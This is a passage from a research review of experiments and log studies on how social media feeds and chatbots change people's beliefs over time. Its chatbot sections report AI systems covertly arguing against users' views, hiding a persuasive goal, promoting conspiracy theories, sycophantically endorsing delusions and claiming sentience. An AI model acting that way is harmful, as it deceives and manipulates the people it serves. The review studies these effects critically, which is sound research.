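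The study provides little evidence about whether its effects lasted. In surveys inside the feed, people who saw less hostile content were about 5 points less angry on a 100-point scale, but emotions did not differ significantly by the final survey. It is unknown whether the extra warmth towards the other party lasted longer than a day or so after the treatment.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used the same technique for much longer. From September 2024 to February 2025, they tested five rankers simultaneously on Facebook, Reddit and X. Three of the rankers had won a competition among researchers. One ranker moved compassionate or reasoned posts up, and another also moved insults and outrage down. A third added news from credible sources, a fourth added posts that both parties would find valuable, and a fifth added posts that broke political stereotypes.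 The reference policy was each platform's usual ranking, and the sample was 9,386 people.

Taken together, the five rankers reduced affective polarization by 0.027 SD. Stray and colleagues report this as significant at the 5% level, so the 95% interval excludes zero and extends no further than about 0.054. The ranker that also moved outrage down (0.042 SD) and the one that added news (0.044 SD) each had a significant effect on its own, and all five estimates were reductions. The trial found no effect on support for political violence, empathy for the other party or knowledge of the news, even for the ranker that added news.

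People also rated their experience of the platforms slightly worse (−0.038 SD), mainly because of the rankers that added news or broke stereotypes. They spent less time on Facebook and Reddit but 0.32 minutes a day more on X. A less polarizing feed may therefore reduce engagement only a little, but users may not like it as much.

Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5-point result with the 2.1 points reported by Piccardi and colleagues, but the figures measure different things. Piccardi and colleagues report the change in warmth towards the other party, whereas Stray and colleagues report the change in the gap between people's ratings of the two parties. Part of the change in that gap came from people rating their own party less warmly, so the effect on feelings about the other party was smaller than 1.5 points.

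It is smaller still because the extension worked only on desktop computers, and most people use social media mainly on their phones, where their feeds stayed the same.

The estimate is also less secure than a sample of 9,386 suggests. The sample counts everyone who kept the extension for a week and answered one survey, but the final survey got only 3,739 responses. Stray and colleagues found no sign that dropout rates differed between groups. However, only about 30 of every 1,000 people who started the screening survey ended up taking part, at a cost of $60 to $65 each, according to *Experiment Launched! Project Midpoint Update*, a progress report from the project. People willing to let researchers monitor and rearrange their feeds for months may react to those feeds differently than other people would.

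At that price, detecting an effect of 0.027 SD with 80% power would cost roughly $900,000 to $1 million for a single ranker. This requires about 7,750 people in each of two groups, assuming a baseline measure that correlates 0.8 with the outcome. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 664 people in which an extension hid toxic posts from randomly chosen users for six weeks. Under the same assumptions, a trial of that size can reliably detect effects of about 0.13 SD or more, nearly five times 0.027 SD.

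### Giving both groups the same treatment at the end

None of these trials returned everyone to the same feed and then followed them for months to see which effects lasted. Google had developed a design for this a decade earlier to study advertising. Showing more ads next to search results could look profitable in a short test, but users might learn to ignore the ads over several months.

Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* why running a longer test isn't enough to reveal this learning. The two groups see different ads throughout, and the immediate effect of this is often much larger than the effect of learning. The immediate effect also changes with the seasons and with other updates to the system, so a difference between the groups that grows from January to April need not mean that users have changed.

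Their solution has three stages.

1. In the *pre-period*, both groups get the existing ads (A). They should behave alike, which checks that the randomisation worked.
2. In the *treatment period*, typically about three months, one group gets the new ads (B) and the other stays on A.
3. In the *post-period*, both groups get A. The ads no longer differ, so any difference in behaviour comes from what the previous months did to the users.

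Suppose B shows more ads. If users who had B click on 2.7% of ads in the post-period and the others click on 3.0%, months of extra ads have made users 10% less likely to click on an ad.

This design gives an answer only at the end, so Hohnhold and colleagues added a second experiment. Each day, a new random set of users from the pool on A gets B for that day only. On day 60, these users are seeing B almost for the first time, while the long-term group has had it for 60 days. Both groups see the same kind of ads that day, so the difference between them measures 60 days of learning. The daily comparisons track the learning as it happens.

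Across ten changes to Google's ads, the learning followed roughly the curve

L(t) = L∞ × (1 − e^(−λt)),

where L(t) is the change in users after t days, L∞ is the level at which it settles, and λ is the speed. This is the same shape as a belief that gets an equal push every day while a fixed share of the accumulated shift, e^(−λ), survives to the next. The results affected Google's business. Because the long-term effects on smartphones were strong, the company cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years.

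The same design would work for feeds. After six months on different rankers, all users could return to the platform's usual ranking, and surveys one day, one month and three months later would show how fast the difference between groups faded. The daily comparison could show whether a belief was still changing or had stabilized.

The same feed policy can show different posts to users who follow different accounts. If Gauthier and colleagues had put all their participants on the newest-first feed at the end, those coming from the ranked feed would still have seen more conservative posts, because they followed more conservative accounts. Any remaining difference in clicks would then reflect both changed tastes and different feeds. A platform would have to show both groups identical posts to measure the change in tastes alone, but it should leave the followed accounts as they are to measure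 the whole lasting effect of the ranked feed.

### Comparing the null and positive results

| Trial | Length | Change and reference policy | Outcome | Effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nyhan and colleagues | 3 months | Fewer like-minded sources, against usual ranking | Eight political attitudes | Seven within ±0.03 SD |
| Guess and colleagues | 3 months | Newest-first, against usual ranking | Polarization and political attitudes | None detected |
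| Gauthier and colleagues, on | 7 weeks | Usual ranking, against newest-first | Views on policy and news | +0.12 SD (0.04 to 0.21) |
| Gauthier and colleagues, off | 7 weeks | Newest-first, against usual ranking | Views on policy and news | +0.02 SD (about −0.03 to 0.06) |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 7 days | Less hostile content, against usual ranking | Warmth towards other party | +2.1 points (0.15 to 4.06) |
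| Stray and colleagues | Up to 6 months | Five new rankers, against usual ranking | Affective polarization | −0.027 SD (excludes zero) |

Trial length does not explain which trials found effects, since one of the positive results came after a week and two of the null results came after three months. Very short exposure may still be too brief to produce an effect. Stray and colleagues cite experiments on YouTube recommendations by Liu and colleagues (2025), in which short-term exposure to filter bubbles had limited effects on polarization. Stray and colleagues caution, however, that results from simulated platforms may not carry over to real ones.

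The type of change made to the feed seems to matter more. The trials that reduced affective polarization targeted posts by their content, for instance by moving hostile ones down. Changing the source or order of posts without regard to their content affects hostile posts only indirectly. The results also depend on which outcome is measured, since the same seven weeks on X changed users' opinions about the news but not their feelings about the parties.

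The null and positive results conflict less than they appear to. The Facebook trial of like-minded sources ruled out effects larger than about 0.1 SD on most attitudes, and the effect that Stray and colleagues found is about a quarter of that size. Every estimate of affective polarization reported in SD units is close to zero, and the trials differ mainly in whether their estimates are statistically distinguishable from zero.

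All of these trials compare one feed with another, so they cannot detect an effect that both feeds share. Gauthier and colleagues point to experiments in which researchers paid people to leave Facebook. Quitting in 2018 reduced political polarization. Quitting during the 2020 election reduced support for Trump, though that result did not meet the researchers' own threshold for significance. The ranking algorithm may therefore account for only part of a platform's effect on its users.

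The positive results suggest that the effects of a feed level off early instead of building up week after week. If a week with less hostile content adds 2.1 points of warmth and every week's gain lasted, six months would add about 55 points, more than half of the scale. Stray and colleagues found a change of less than 1.5 points after several months, though the comparison is not clean because their rankers were different and reached only part of people's social media use. The people on X who caught up with long-term users in seven weeks also fit this pattern. Similarly, Milli and colleagues found that algorithmically chosen tweets immediately worsened people's feelings about their opponents, but seven weeks on a similar feed left no detectable trace in affective polarization.

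Stray and colleagues believe that their trial lasted long enough to capture "equilibrium effects", because users tend to adjust to a new ranking within about three months. That equilibrium applies to individual users on a platform that otherwise stays the same. They expect that polarization would fall more if everyone's feed changed, because users would influence one another and creators would have new incentives. They may be right, but creators could also learn to imitate whatever the ranker promotes without becoming less hostile. A trial that changes the feeds of a few thousand scattered users can't show which would happen.

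## Experiments with chatbots, from one conversation to eight weeks

Chatbots are much easier to experiment on than feeds, because a researcher can change how a chatbot replies with a paragraph of instructions, while changing what people see in a feed takes a platform's cooperation or a browser extension. Most experiments cover one conversation on a subject the researcher picked and survey people straight afterwards. A few have followed people for weeks. In the largest of those described here, eight weeks with a chatbot that covertly argued against people's views moved their opinions about a tenth as far as one open argument did.

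### What one conversation can do

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) asked people how much they agreed with statements about British politics before and after chatting with a language model instructed to persuade them. Talking to GPT-4o moved opinions 2.9 percentage points (41%) more than reading a message from the same model, which implies shifts of about 7 points for the message and 10 for the conversation. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained, or roughly 4 points.

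*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports four experiments that randomly assigned each participant to an AI persuader, a human persuader, or an AI that chatted about a non-political topic. Participants did not know whether their partner was human, and the software blocked copying and pasting to stop the human persuaders from using AI text. According to Tadepalli's summary in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), AIs moved people's views about 5 points further than champion debaters and professional canvassers did, across nearly 20,000 conversations. Only about 14% of the AI's effect remained at follow-up, much less than Hackenburg and colleagues found. Differences in the issues, the models or the delay before follow-up may explain the gap.

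Opinions of well-known politicians are harder to shift. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* describes an experiment before the 2024 American election in which voters chatted for about six minutes with a bot that favoured either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Trump supporters moved almost 4 points towards Harris after talking to the pro-Harris bot, and Harris supporters moved just over 2 points towards Trump after talking to the pro-Trump bot. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland. People who talked to a bot for their own candidate became more attached to that candidate.

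These are large effects by the standards of political campaigning. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

In *Just the Facts*, conversations with an AI lowered belief in a conspiracy theory by about 9 to 12 points on a 100-point scale, or roughly half a standard deviation. Because the analysis included only people who started at or above the midpoint of the scale, their ratings would probably have fallen a little anyway. The second of the paper's two studies therefore included a control group that talked to the AI about something unrelated.

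Language models can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and had a language model argue for or against it. Both versions changed average belief substantially. People who heard the case for the theory rated the model as more informative and trusted AI more afterwards, which could make a second conversation more effective than the first. Later corrections reversed the increase in belief, and instructing the model to give only accurate information greatly reduced it. One model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the theories.

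In nearly all these experiments, the chatbot starts arguing about the chosen subject at once, and an attentive participant can guess what it is trying to do. Whether that matters is disputed. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, opinions moved 12.6 points when participants got no notice, 13.1 when a notice told them the chatbot was an AI, and 6.3 when a card also quoted its instructions. One of those instructions was to conceal the persuasive goal, so some participants may have been reacting to the deceit. In *Just the Facts*, announcing the AI's persuasive intent did not detectably weaken its effect. On this evidence, a chatbot that hides its purpose should be at least as persuasive as one that admits it, provided it presents its arguments.

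### Eight weeks of covert argument

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first spent eight weeks using a custom-built chatbot that argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, without revealing that it was doing so. The second used the same kind of chatbot without this modification. The third also used the unmodified chatbot, then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

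The covert chatbot moved attitudes by 0.034 SD, and the open conversation moved them by 0.36 SD. On a question with two answers, those shifts correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points. The 0.034 SD shift is a policy effect, so it includes any change in how people used the chatbot.

The third group is the cleverest part of the design because it shows that opinions on this policy could be moved. If one conversation can shift the answers by 21 points, many of the participants can't have been very committed. (On a bell curve, a shift of 0.36 SD would carry only about 14% of people past the middle.) The covert chatbot barely changed these opinions, even though they were easy to change.

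The trial's estimate of 0.034 SD is imprecise. With three equal groups and no dropout, the 95% interval would be about ±0.05 SD with an excellent baseline measure and ±0.09 SD with no baseline measure. The true effect could easily be zero, or two or three times the estimate. A real shift of one percentage point across a whole electorate could decide a close vote, so the difference between zero and 0.034 matters, but the trial is too small to distinguish them.

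The reference policy is also a chatbot, and chatbots without instructions to persuade can still affect opinions. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, an ordinary AI moved the opinions of people with opposite leanings closer together. If Kalla's unmodified chatbot gave balanced answers about the economic policy, it was already giving each user some arguments against their view, and the modified one could only add to them. Measuring the total influence of a chatbot would require a fourth group with no chatbot.

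### Persuasion offered and persuasion received

The covert chatbot could argue only with people who brought the subject up. Someone who spent eight weeks asking for recipes and help with spreadsheets belonged to the persuasion group and received no persuasion. Suppose the modified chatbot behaved exactly like the ordinary one until the topic first arose. Then

average effect = share of users who raised the topic × average effect on those users.

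An average of 0.034 SD is compatible with very different values on the right-hand side.

| Share who raised the topic | Implied effect on those who did |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.68 SD |
| 10% | 0.34 SD |
| 25% | 0.14 SD |
| 50% | 0.07 SD |
| 100% | 0.034 SD |

If one person in ten raised the policy, covert argument was about as persuasive as the open conversation but reached few people. If everyone raised it, covert argument hardly worked. The 0.034 figure may be enough for someone deciding whether to worry about a chatbot with a hidden slant on one issue, but estimating what the chatbot could do to people who talk politics with it every day requires knowing which row is right.

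Researchers can use transcripts to answer this by directly comparing the users in each group who ever raised the policy. Comparing people by what happened in their conversations is normally risky, because the chatbot helped to shape those conversations. Here, though, the first mention of the policy comes before the two chatbots have behaved differently, so users who raise it should be equally common in both groups, and alike on average, as long as researchers identify mentions the same way in both. If these users were 10% of the sample, the estimate would be about three times as precise as dividing the overall difference by 0.10.

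This only works for the first mention. A user who gets an unexpectedly stubborn reply may drop the subject for good, or return to it every evening to try to win the argument. After that, the number of covert arguments a person receives depends on how they reacted to the earlier ones. Comparing people who received ten with people who received two would mix the effect of the arguments with the temperament of people who keep arguing. Separating the two calls for g-methods.

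Timing may exaggerate the tenfold gap. The open conversation came at the end, when some of the covert arguments could have been weeks old and their effects partly faded. If open persuasion faded as it did for Hackenburg and colleagues, its effect would fall from 0.36 SD to between 0.13 and 0.15 SD after a month. If only 14% of the effect survived, it would be 0.05 SD. The covert effect would also keep fading, though perhaps more slowly, since it had already partly faded. Open persuasion would probably still have the larger effect, but the gap would be much smaller.

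### Four weeks on one subject

*LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) used a different design, in which every participant talked with a language model. In spring 2025, Italian adults each discussed one subject, either climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about maths, with a model once a week for four weeks. Each participant began by writing at least 50 words about their own position, and each conversation lasted ten turns. The researchers randomly assigned each person to GPT-4o, Claude, DeepSeek or Mistral.

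After each session, participants rated how strongly they held their initial arguments, how much the conversation had changed their views, and how human the model seemed. They also divided an imaginary €100 between themselves and a charity. Their answers were steady, with the typical rating moving by about 10 points on a 100-point scale from one week to the next. People who began at one end of the scale seldom moved to the other. Many who said the conversations had changed their views still reported holding their initial arguments strongly.

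Carrillo and colleagues interpret this as inertia, meaning that people feel influenced without giving up their position. They may be right, but the design can't establish it. There was no group without AI, so it's unclear how the same ratings would have changed over four weeks of ordinary life. Participants also first rated their conviction after the first conversation. If that conversation had lowered everyone's conviction by 15 points and the next three had only kept it there, the four ratings would be steady and the drop would not appear in the data. During the first three turns, the website also offered participants ready-made challenges, such as asking the model whether it was sure, which probably made them more resistant than people chatting at home.

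The evidence is weaker still for the title's claim that only susceptible people can be persuaded. People who trusted AI more, and those who were more agreeable or extraverted, reported larger changes of opinion. But the study did not randomise trust, and people who trust chatbots may be more willing to credit one with changing their minds. Trust can also change during the study. Carrillo and colleagues cite evidence that trust in AI advice depends on earlier experience with it, yet their regression treats trust as a stable trait. If a good first session raised someone's trust and that made later sessions more persuasive, adjusting for trust would hide part of the chatbot's effect, as adjusting for interest did in the tap-water example.

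In the same regressions, measured characteristics of the person and the conversation explained about 17% of the variation in reported opinion change. Adding a separate intercept for each participant raised this to 55%. Much of the explained variation therefore came from stable differences between people, which could be differences in susceptibility or just in how they use a slider.

Participation was also selective. The researchers invited 2,545 people, 814 completed all four sessions, and 770 remained after quality checks. People who find it tiresome to argue with a chatbot about climate change are presumably underrepresented in the final sample.

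### Three weeks with a companion

Many people talk to chatbots mostly about themselves, so studies of beliefs about public issues may miss the effects of repeated use. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a popular companion app, or playing word games such as Wordle. Participants uploaded screenshots as proof and earned weekly bonuses for continuing, and both groups averaged 6.6 days a week.

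At the end, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health, or how they thought the daily task had affected their relationships. On days 7 and 14, the Replika users reported a stronger wish for company and support (about 1.9 versus 1.5 on a 5-point scale), but by day 21 the difference was no longer significant. With so many outcomes and survey dates, a couple of significant differences are weak evidence of an effect. If the effect was real, it was temporary, and a trial with a single survey at the end would have missed it.

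The null result mostly rules out large effects, because the 155 people who finished were only enough to reliably detect a difference of about 0.45 SD, several times the size of most effects in this field. This reduces the apparent conflict with the experiment in which 625 ChatGPT users became less lonely after two weeks without AI. That experiment was larger, involved a different kind of chatbot, and took AI away from people who already used it, whereas Guingrich and Graziano gave people a new daily task. Starting and stopping AI use need not have equal and opposite effects, as the trials on X suggest for feeds.

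Guingrich and Graziano put more weight on a second finding. Replika users who saw the chatbot as more humanlike also reported that it had more impact on their relationships, mostly for the better. People who wanted company at the start were more likely to see it that way. Guingrich and Graziano propose that wanting company leads people to see a mind in the chatbot, which then leads to social effects.

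Participants were randomly assigned to use Replika, but not to see it as humanlike, so those who did may differ in other ways, such as how enthusiastically they answer surveys. The word-game group provides a check because its members rated the games on the same questions. In the statistical model, the coefficient linking humanlike ratings to reported impact was 0.31 for the games and 0.30 for Replika. Games like Wordle are unlikely to change friendships, so some of the link in both groups probably comes from a habit of giving high ratings. The link did look more robust over time for Replika, with a plain correlation of 0.52 by day 21, compared with 0.23 for the games. But seeing Replika as humanlike did not predict scores on the separate social health questionnaire, where a real change in people's relationships ought to have appeared.

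How people perceive the chatbot itself does seem to change with repeated contact. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) invited 110 people who already had an AI companion to talk to a generic chatbot once a week for a month. At first they rated it differently from their own companion, but from the third week the ratings converged. About a quarter of the participants dropped out, and if they were the ones who found the bot least like their companion, the average ratings would have converged without anyone changing their mind. In the five-day Google DeepMind experiment, participants in every condition also came to feel closer to the chatbot.

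### Assigned features and chosen hours

The longer trials mix results that rest on a lottery with results that rest on what people happened to do.

| Trial | What the lottery decided | What varied without it | Result that rests on the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalla | Covert, ordinary, or ordinary plus one open conversation | How often the policy came up | Shifts of 0.034 and 0.36 SD |
| Carrillo and colleagues | Which of four language models | Trust in AI, tone of the conversation, dropout | Differences between the models |
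| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika or word games | How human the chatbot seemed | No significant difference in loneliness or social health |

Participants in chatbot trials usually choose how many hours they use the chatbot. If a trial randomly assigns people to a warm or a neutral chatbot but lets them talk as long as they like, it can measure the effect of warmth but not of heavy use, since lonely people may chat more. According to Guingrich and Graziano, the four-week trial that Fang and colleagues of MIT and OpenAI published in 2025 had no control group. Without a control group, a trial can compare different kinds of chatbot use, but it can't compare using a chatbot with not using one.

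G-methods can account for participants choosing their own hours of use, but neither Carrillo and colleagues nor Guingrich and Graziano applied them. The former used mixed models and random forests, and the latter used rank tests, correlations and a mediation model. Applying g-methods would require weekly records of both loneliness and hours, and the hours would have to vary. Guingrich and Graziano's bonuses got nearly everyone to do the task nearly every day, which is excellent for comparing Replika with word games but makes it hard to learn how the effect depends on the amount of use.

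Randomising the size of the bonuses would make hours vary by chance, so researchers could use bonus size as an instrumental variable, provided the money itself did not affect loneliness. But the people who chat more when paid may not be the people whose use causes concern.

### Assistants that agree with everyone

An assistant can flatter its user by praising their reasoning in a conversation about tax, a quarrel or a poem, whereas covert persuasion requires the right topic to come up. Nearly everyone offered a flattering assistant therefore receives the flattery. For the same total exposure, a small effect per conversation would have far more chances to accumulate with flattery than with covert persuasion.

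Flattery may also change how confident people are in their opinions, which a question about the opinions alone would miss. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), which studies how people judge sycophantic AI, has participants discuss statements, such as that a four-day week should become standard. Before each discussion, they rate how much they agree and, separately, how confident they are. Someone who already agrees with the four-day week has little room to agree more, but can become much more confident.

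The short trials do not settle how strong this is. Conlon and Schwardmann found that a sycophantic AI did not push people further apart than having no chat, but in the election experiment, a bot that argued for a voter's own candidate strengthened the voter's support. A partisan bot supplies new arguments for one side, whereas a sycophantic one may mostly endorse what the user has already written. Both experiments measured people right after a brief chat. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, which also used short interactions, acknowledges that hundreds of real interactions over months could have different effects.

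### How far the eight-week result reaches

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger that AI persuasion poses to democracies, because chatbots cannot force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) had already predicted that most people will keep consuming little political news even when AI is everywhere, which leaves few opportunities for lasting persuasion. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, had also argued that persuasive ability may be hard to turn into influence. Eight days before Kalla's paper appeared, Tadepalli reported having looked for AI persuasion outside experiments and found no evidence of it.

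This is convincing for a chatbot that discusses a political issue only if the user mentions it. The single-conversation experiments measure the effect on people who hear the whole argument, but most people open a chatbot for other reasons.

Alternatively, one economic policy over eight weeks may be too narrow a test. The trial leaves the long-run effect fairly uncertain. Suppose the policy kept coming up at the same rate for a year and each covert argument shifted views as much as the last. If half of the accumulated shift persisted from each week to the next, the total would stay at 0.034 SD. If 90% persisted, it would level off near 0.06 SD. It would reach 0.22 SD only if all of the shift persisted, which is unlikely because follow-ups to single conversations found that most of the effect had gone within a month or so.

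The restriction to one issue is a more serious limitation. A company or government that wanted to slant a chatbot would have no reason to stop at one policy. If 9% of users raised each issue, and the chatbot was slanted on 30 issues, 94% of users would encounter the slant at least once, assuming users raised the issues independently. The true share would be lower, because the same talkative minority would raise many of the issues. The average shift on any one issue would still be tiny, and a trial that asked about only one would produce results much like Kalla's.

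Kalla's chatbot did not bring the subject up itself, but another chatbot could. Users would soon notice if it kept steering recipe requests towards economic policy, though they might miss subtler steering. *Whale You Go Green?* (2026) cites research in which people seldom detected manipulative turns in a conversation. Some users would raise the subject themselves, for example by asking a chatbot the night before an election how to vote. Their exchange would be close to the open conversation, and any effect would have little time to fade before they voted.

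## Logs and surveys from deployed systems

In trials, researchers usually recruit people and tell them what to use and how often. Logs show how people use a system without pay or instructions, and they are large enough to include behaviour too rare to appear in a trial. But logs record only words and clicks, and the largest studies of chatbot logs did not measure users' beliefs before and after, so researchers can only infer belief change from the text.

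### Millions of conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. They looked for *disempowerment potential*, the risk that a conversation would lead users to hold false beliefs, adopt the AI's moral judgments, or act in ways that did not fit their own values. A language model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable model rated the rest from "none" to "severe".

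Severe potential for false beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations (about one in 1,300). In some of these, Claude confirmed a user's suspicion that they were the target of a surveillance plot. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of harm, compared with under 1% of those on software development.

Rates as low as 0.076% are sensitive to mistakes by the rating model. If it wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,000, those errors would account for about two thirds of a 0.076% rate. Over 95% of its ratings were within one step of a human's on the four-step scale, but that doesn't measure how often it gets the top step wrong. Sharma and colleagues advise against treating the rates as precise.

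The study's closest measure of belief change is what it calls *actualized* reality distortion, meaning signs in the conversation that the user had adopted a false belief. For example, a user might thank Claude for opening their eyes to a conspiracy and then send someone an angry message about it. Such signs appeared in 0.048% of conversations. Sharma and colleagues think the true rate is probably higher, because users can change their minds without showing it in the chat. It could also be lower, because the distortion usually began with Claude agreeing with something the user already suspected, and without a rating of the user's belief from before the conversation, researchers can't tell how much the agreement added.

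Sharma and colleagues also classified over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Disempowerment potential became more common over that year, even within the riskiest subjects. The rise may reflect a change in which conversations were rated rather than a change in Claude's effect on people. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 rated conversations show disempowerment potential and 400 are complaints about plain errors. If a better model makes no such errors, the same 50 conversations are now out of 600, and the rate rises from 5% to 8.3%. Sharma and colleagues could not separate this explanation from several others.

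Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with disempowerment potential and to those in which they seemed to have adopted a false belief. They did so less often when they had acted on Claude's advice in ways that did not fit their values, which they often regretted. Satisfaction scores can therefore help detect actions that users regret, such as sending a text message, but not false beliefs that users are happy with.

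Privacy restrictions limited Sharma and colleagues to one conversation at a time, so they could not follow anyone from week to week. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) did follow individuals in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*. They used automated classifiers to search more than 3 million conversations for emotional cues, such as pet names or signs of loneliness. For the study, OpenAI stored only the classifiers' labels, linked to each user's internal identifier. The researchers focused on people who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode on at least one day.

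Of the roughly 6,000 heavy users in the main analysis, most hardly ever triggered most of the classifiers, while a few triggered them in more than half of their conversations. Over three months, the cues that the classifiers detect mostly declined or stayed level, but they increased in a small group of users. Some of the decline may be an artefact of selecting people on a day of exceptionally heavy use, since use usually falls after such a day. Phang and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the increases came from the model or from events in users' lives.

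The researchers also received 4,076 replies to a pop-up survey in November 2024. About 400 respondents had enough English conversations to compare with their answers, and those who called ChatGPT a friend showed more emotional cues, so the classifiers do reflect something about how people see the chatbot. But the survey ran only once, so it cannot show whether anyone's view of ChatGPT had changed. OpenAI also ran a four-week trial with MIT, partly because of limits like this.

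### Conversations with delusional users

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected the chat logs of 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Many belonged to a support group for such users. The researchers used a language model to check 391,562 messages for 28 kinds of content.

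Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and the chatbot presented itself as sentient in 21.2% of its own. More than 70% of the chatbot's messages were sycophantic, but this broad category included summarising what the user had just said. After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation lasted more than twice as long on average. Romantic interest may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed may be more likely to express it.

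These rates cannot show what makes delusions more likely, because Moore and colleagues included only logs with signs of delusion. A chatbot that flatters these 19 people in 70% of its messages might flatter other users just as often. Finding out would require a comparison group of equally heavy users who showed no signs of delusion.

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used nearly the same set of messages to estimate who influenced whom. In their statistical model, each message that endorses a delusion makes further delusional messages from either side more likely, an effect that fades over time. The model measures influence in log-odds, where an increase of 1.09 roughly triples the odds that a message is delusional.

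| Influence | Strength of one message | Turns until half has faded | Average over the chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A user's delusional message had a strong effect on the chatbot's reply, but this effect nearly disappeared within a few turns. The chatbot's influence on the user was weaker at first but lasted longer. On average, the largest influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones, which suggests that once a chatbot has endorsed a delusion, it tends to keep endorsing it. A version of the model in which the chatbot had no influence on the user fit the data much worse.

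The better fit shows that the chatbot's messages help predict the user's, but Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show that the chatbot's messages caused the user's. Adjusting for everything the chatbot had read could rule out confounding by the user's state of mind, but the model uses yes-or-no labels instead of the text. Someone who is becoming manic might write in an increasingly grand style before saying anything delusional, and the chatbot might reply in the same style and endorse a delusion. If the user's next message is then delusional because of the mania, the model would wrongly attribute it to the chatbot's reply.

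The labels add to the problem. The language model that assigned them used the three preceding messages as context, so a user who writes "yes, exactly" may get a delusional label because of what the chatbot had just said. Using context is sensible, but it builds a correlation between the user's and the chatbot's labels into the data. When human raters checked the labels, a majority disagreed with about a third of the delusional labels on user messages.

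Mehta and colleagues rule out as unethical an experiment that would provoke delusions. Researchers can still study the chatbot's half of the loop experimentally, without endangering anyone, by giving a model a real conversation history and reading what it writes next. *DelusionEval* (2026) does this with 677 histories from the chats of 18 users who had experienced delusional spirals, and finds that current chatbots still behave in ways typical of such spirals. Researchers could also replace the chatbot's earlier delusional replies with sober ones, to see how much of its next reply comes from staying consistent with what it had already said. To study how people respond, a company could give a random group of users a version designed to interrupt these conversations, which is much easier to defend than a version designed to encourage them.

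### Reading belief change from a transcript

If software could estimate from a transcript how much someone's beliefs had changed, companies could measure belief change in millions of conversations without a survey. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this is possible with 1,035 people in the United States and Britain. Each chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and rated a related belief from 0 to 100. They rated it again after five to ten rounds of conversation with GPT-4o. The researchers randomly varied whether they gave GPT-4o a hidden aim, whether that aim was harmful or benign, and whether they gave it a profile of the user.

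They then had language models assess the transcripts, first with prompts from four earlier systems for detecting manipulation or rating persuasion. Eight of the nine scores had almost no correlation with the size of the belief shift (−0.05 to 0.04). The ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of 0.137. Shen and colleagues point out that these systems may still be good at detecting manipulative language, since a message can be manipulative without changing beliefs, or change them while looking innocent.

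Asking language models to predict the second rating worked better. The correlation between predicted and actual shifts ranged from 0.38 to 0.46, and the rank correlation reached 0.44. GPT-4o did best. Giving the models people's demographics and personality scores made little difference.

GPT-4o's predictions of how much people's ratings shifted had a typical error of 20 points. The shifts had an SD of about 22, so the predictions were only about 10% more accurate than assuming that everyone moved by the average amount. The models were also given each person's first rating, which an ordinary chat log does not contain. The first rating helps predict the shift because extreme ratings tend to become milder. If the two ratings had the same spread and a correlation of 0.7, the first rating alone would have a correlation of −0.39 with the shift. A formula that used only the first rating might therefore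 do nearly as well as the language models.

Averaging over a million transcripts cancels random errors but not systematic ones. GPT-4o underestimated the average shift by 1.3 points, and Meta's Llama overestimated it by 2.8. Errors of that size could hide a small cumulative effect like the 0.034 SD in Kalla's eight-week trial, which would be about one point on a scale with an SD of 30. In a comparison of two chatbots, the error would cancel if it were the same for both. But Llama overestimated the shift by more when GPT-4o had a harmful aim, so using Llama as the judge could make a harmful chatbot look more influential than it was.

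A transcript also rarely contains enough to establish that a user adopted a belief from an AI. Guingrich and colleagues count a belief as adopted only if it depends on what the AI wrote, the person reasons or acts on it, and it persists. A user might mention acting on advice, but the chat seldom shows whether they would have held the same belief anyway or will still hold it in six months. Shen and colleagues' ratings came immediately after the conversation, so they can't show persistence either.

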